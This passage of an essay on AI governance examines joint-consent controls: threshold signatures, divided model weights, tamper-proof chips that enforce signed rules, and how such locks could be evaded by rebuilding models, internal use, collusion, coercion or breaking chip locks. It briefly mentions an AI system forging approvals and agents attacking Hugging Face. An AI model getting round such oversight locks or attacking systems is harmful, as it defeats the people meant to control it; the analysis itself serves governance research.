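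Anyone who reassembles a key from its shares then has the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each key-holder use a share to produce part of a digital signature. Any m of the n parts combine into a valid signature, so nobody ever holds the complete key. Firms that look after cryptocurrency already use this method. The signatures are only as secure as the mathematics behind them, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are a reminder that an AI system might one day forge an approval.

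A signature also proves only that the key-holders agreed. Some check has to block unsigned runs, and a builder that owns the computers can remove it. Dividing the model itself avoids this problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists shared model governance as an unsolved problem. Under shared governance, training or running a model requires every party's agreement. One approach gives each party some of the weights. Another lets the parties compute together on encrypted data that none of them can read. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) proposes placing different layers of a model on different servers, so that if even one server is honest, the others cannot reconstruct the model.

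The third method builds the agreement requirement into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could block work that broke a set of rules, and accept new rules only when enough key-holders had signed them. It could also require several governments to approve each large new training run.

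| Mechanism | What needs more than one party | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | Opening a vault or running a sensitive command | In use |
| Threshold signatures | Approving an instruction | In use, for example to protect cryptocurrency |
| Divided model weights | Running or retraining a model | Research |
| Quorum hardware | Using the chips | Proposed |

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted the chips ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimate that if manufacturers built the locks into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace the others in frontier development. If work had begun in April 2025, the date on the paper, the replacement would be complete in late 2028 at the earliest. Adding parts to existing chips, or changing their low-level software, would be quicker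 but less secure.

Even perfect hardware would enforce only part of what Yudkowsky asks for. He wants both sides to agree on a task, but a chip can only check the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, where the computation looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. A chip could block a training run above a certain size until both sides had signed, but people would have to judge most individual tasks from a description, and the side that wrote it might lie.

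### Rebuilding the system without the lock

A party that can make its own copy of the system doesn't need anyone's consent. In the invented example, if the overseer could certainly rebuild the system to obey it alone, the risk would return to 0.10. If both sides could, the risk would be 0.19. If only the overseer could try, with probability r of succeeding, the risk would be 0.01 + 0.09r. At r = 0.5, that is 0.055, the same risk as with a correlation of 0.5.

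Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, studied a small version of this problem at the AI company DeepMind. They asked how much training someone would need to restore a model's performance with only some of its weights, plus the original training data or a simulator of the model's environment. They tested this on image recognition and video games. Models that had learned games by trial and error were harder to restore, because the person restoring them had no recordings of the finished model playing. Which weights were missing affected the difficulty more than how many were missing.

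Two parties could therefore each hold half of a model and still have very unequal power, because one half might be much easier to recreate. Martic and colleagues conclude only that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive. Even there, the protection may not last, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. A split that would take two years to get around when the parties agree to it might later take only a few months.

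The builder also has the advantage of holding the whole model when ordinary training ends, so the overseer has to trust it to delete the original after handing over a share. Petrie and colleagues' chips could remove this advantage by encrypting the weights before they leave the device, so that only certain other chips could read them.

A government may not need to rebuild anything if it can turn to another supplier, as the Pentagon could in its dispute with Anthropic. One company's veto therefore does little to constrain a government unless all the suppliers are under the same rule.

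The rule would also have to cover a model's use inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may acquire sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons through systems they never release. A builder that needed consent only for releases could also use an unreleased model to help build a successor without the lock.

### When both key-holders turn their keys

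Joint consent assumes, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* states, that malicious collusion between two people is much less likely than misconduct by one. That is probably true of office fraud. It is less certain when the prize is control of a very powerful AI system, because the two sides could share it and both gain more than any honest career would bring them. The arithmetic treats each side's willingness to cheat as fixed, but a builder who wants to cheat can offer the overseer a share, as in Jean Tirole's theory of supervisors.

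Computer security guidance commonly recommends rotating the people who give the second approval, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. As with rotating auditors, this leaves overseers knowing less about what they are approving.

Even honest key-holders can be coerced. Pedersen describes a 1983 robbery at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers had learned from an employee who the two guards were. They poured flammable liquid over both men, forced them to give in, and left with three tons of gold. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland kidnapped relatives of two bank officials who had keys to the same vault, and the officials let the gang take £26.5 million.

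Both gangs succeeded because they knew whom to threaten. Keeping the key-holders' names secret would protect them from coercion, but then journalists and voters could not look for signs that a developer had bribed them. Since an overseer is supposed to answer to the public, publishing the names and protecting the key-holders separately in different places seems the better compromise. It would also help if no single agency guarded all of them.

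### Deadlock, emergencies and favours

If both sides must agree, either can stop work. Under the treaty proposal, the rules for chips would expire after perhaps three months, to make sure that everyone installed the latest version, and the chips would lock if no new rules arrived. One government could then threaten to shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign new ones. To prevent this, a majority could extend the old rules until everyone agreed on replacements.

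If extending the old rules required a majority of the three governments, any two could refuse and make demands on the third. If a single signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres.

Some cryptographic schemes make deadlock less likely in another way. *pMPL* (2022) describes a method for three parties to train a model together, which requires one privileged party but can continue if one of the other two drops out. If a builder held the privileged position and two overseers held the others, the builder would always keep its veto, and the work could continue if one overseer fell ill or went on strike. However, only the privileged party receives the finished model, so the scheme would need changes before it could bind a builder.

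Emergencies are a harder case because reaching two people takes longer than reaching one. Under the guidance on myctrl.tools, organisations should consider this risk when public safety depends on an immediate response. A sensible rule would require both sides to agree before an action starts but let either side stop it. For example, either side should have been able to switch off OpenAI's agents alone when they attacked Hugging Face.

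But stopping can also be dangerous. If an AI system is defending a hospital's network, switching it off helps the attacker. The two sides could agree in advance on a few defensive tasks that continue during a dispute. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest giving chips a basic set of permitted computations that nobody could revoke, which they compare to a bill of rights. They warn that any mistake in that set would be very hard to correct.

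A veto-holder can also sell consent, as an official who controls a licence can. Such a deal need not involve any misuse of the system, so the arithmetic does not count it. *International Security Applications* views bargaining more favourably when countries hold the vetoes. A country that had fallen behind could use its veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and the proposal treats that leverage as the main purpose of the veto.

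The public benefits when a government gives its consent in exchange for stronger safeguards, but an official who gives it in exchange for a job is the only one who gains. Publishing the conditions attached to each approval would make it harder for officials to hide deals of the second kind, though they would still be tempted to make them.

### Rivals who never agreed

A requirement that builders and overseers agree binds only those who accept it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky doubts that even a handful of cooperating governments could stop somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later" unless those governments were willing to start nuclear wars. A builder with no overseer may overtake one whose overseer takes six months to approve each step.

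For countries, the treaty proposal works out when it would pay to stay in an agreement. Two powers value the present balance between them at 1 each. Winning a race is worth W and losing it is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both with probability d, and otherwise the power that breaks the agreement first wins with probability q. Breaking it is then worth W(1 − d)q, and both powers stay in as long as

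W(1 − d)q < 1.

If victory is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds unless the first to break it has about a 74 per cent chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance near 50 per cent, because the other side starts racing too. The result depends heavily on how much the two powers want to win, since if victory is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough to tempt either power to break the agreement.

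Locked chips could make matters worse if one side learned to break the locks. That side could race ahead while the other's chips stayed locked, and could refuse to sign any change that would unlock them. The proposal therefore suggests that agreements that only verify what each side is doing would probably be more stable than agreements enforced by the chips. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't allow a choice between the two, because nobody can enforce the consent it requires and it relies on a promise.

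The model treats each power as a single player that knows the odds, and it leaves out leaders' private interests, which are the source of moral hazard. A leader might personally gain far more from winning than the country would, in which case even a stable agreement between countries could fail. Joint consent inside each country would help, since a leader who needed someone else's approval would find it harder to break the agreement in secret.

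### Who holds the second key

In the treaty proposal, the key-holders would be major states or groups of states, and manufacturers would load the key-holders' public keys into each device during assembly. Smaller states could share one key. More key-holders would make abuse harder and decisions slower. The proposal discusses majority voting as an alternative but predicts that the largest powers would insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise join together to outvote them.

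Within one country, how the approvers are chosen matters as much as how many there are. A company that picks its own overseer in effect controls both approvals. So does a president who can dismiss the overseer and compel the company to obey. In either case the outcome depends on one person's honesty, and the risk returns to 0.10 even though two people still sign. It would be better for a legislature or court to appoint the overseer for a fixed term, and for removal to require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the builder's success. An elected official may not meet that condition, since they may depend on the builder's donations.

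Under those terms, an overseer acting alone can only refuse tasks. It cannot use the system against its enemies, as a government in full control could. Requiring joint consent does not stop the overseer from gaining favours and future jobs by being lenient, as any regulator can. The builder can act without the overseer only by rebuilding the system or by finding something the rule doesn't cover. These exceptions are large at present, but they would shrink if the rule covered training and internal use and applied to every company able to build a similar system.

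### An AI that takes nobody's orders

Joint consent leaves two groups of people sharing a great deal of power for as long as the system runs. Yudkowsky gives the temptations of such power as one reason to eventually want an AI that no human commands. It would act on what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, which he described in a 2004 paper of the same name.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the idea with an example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would want it if they knew what you know. On a far larger scale, the AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act only where most of them would agree. If people all wanted to survive but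 disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would keep them alive and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

This is supposed to reduce moral hazard because the programmers would choose a procedure but not its results. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a powerful AI and given it their own values, they might have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. A procedure based on what they would want after learning and thinking more could have corrected this mistake. Such a procedure could also help rivals agree early on, since nobody would yet know whom the results would favour.

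The temptation returns when programmers can check the AI's plan. They can catch a disastrous error, but they can also override a good plan that they dislike. Arbital proposes letting one person see the result and reply only with a 1 to proceed or a 0 to stop. If the reply is 0, the programmers learn nothing else, perhaps because explosives in the room go off. That person can veto the plan but can't steer the outcome. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* objects that such a check does not make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. That seems right, because a judge who can only approve or reject a plan can't improve it.

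The procedure is not neutral either, because someone has to decide whose wishes count and how to settle conflicts between them. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one method, in which people's idealised selves bargain and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. If 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the others' heaven would be good, the lottery would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. The 1 per cent could then demand almost anything in return for agreeing. Whoever minds a breakdown least has the most power, as with the chips that lock when governments disagree.

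Yudkowsky does not want anyone to build such an AI first. It would pursue an open-ended mission without supervision, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. Its instructions also rely on phrases that are hard to define, such as "know more". Arbital says anyone is unlikely to get all this right on the first attempt, and recommends starting with a Task AGI. *Aligned to whom?*, a later discussion of the same idea, also reserves it for when developers have some ability to aim an AI at a chosen goal.

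People would have to command the first system and later give up that command. Arbital describes a hope that they could set up checks in advance to keep the second project on course. Requiring builders and overseers to agree could be one such check, by stopping either side from using the first system for its own ends in the meantime. But if handing over power also required both sides to agree, either could stay in power by refusing.
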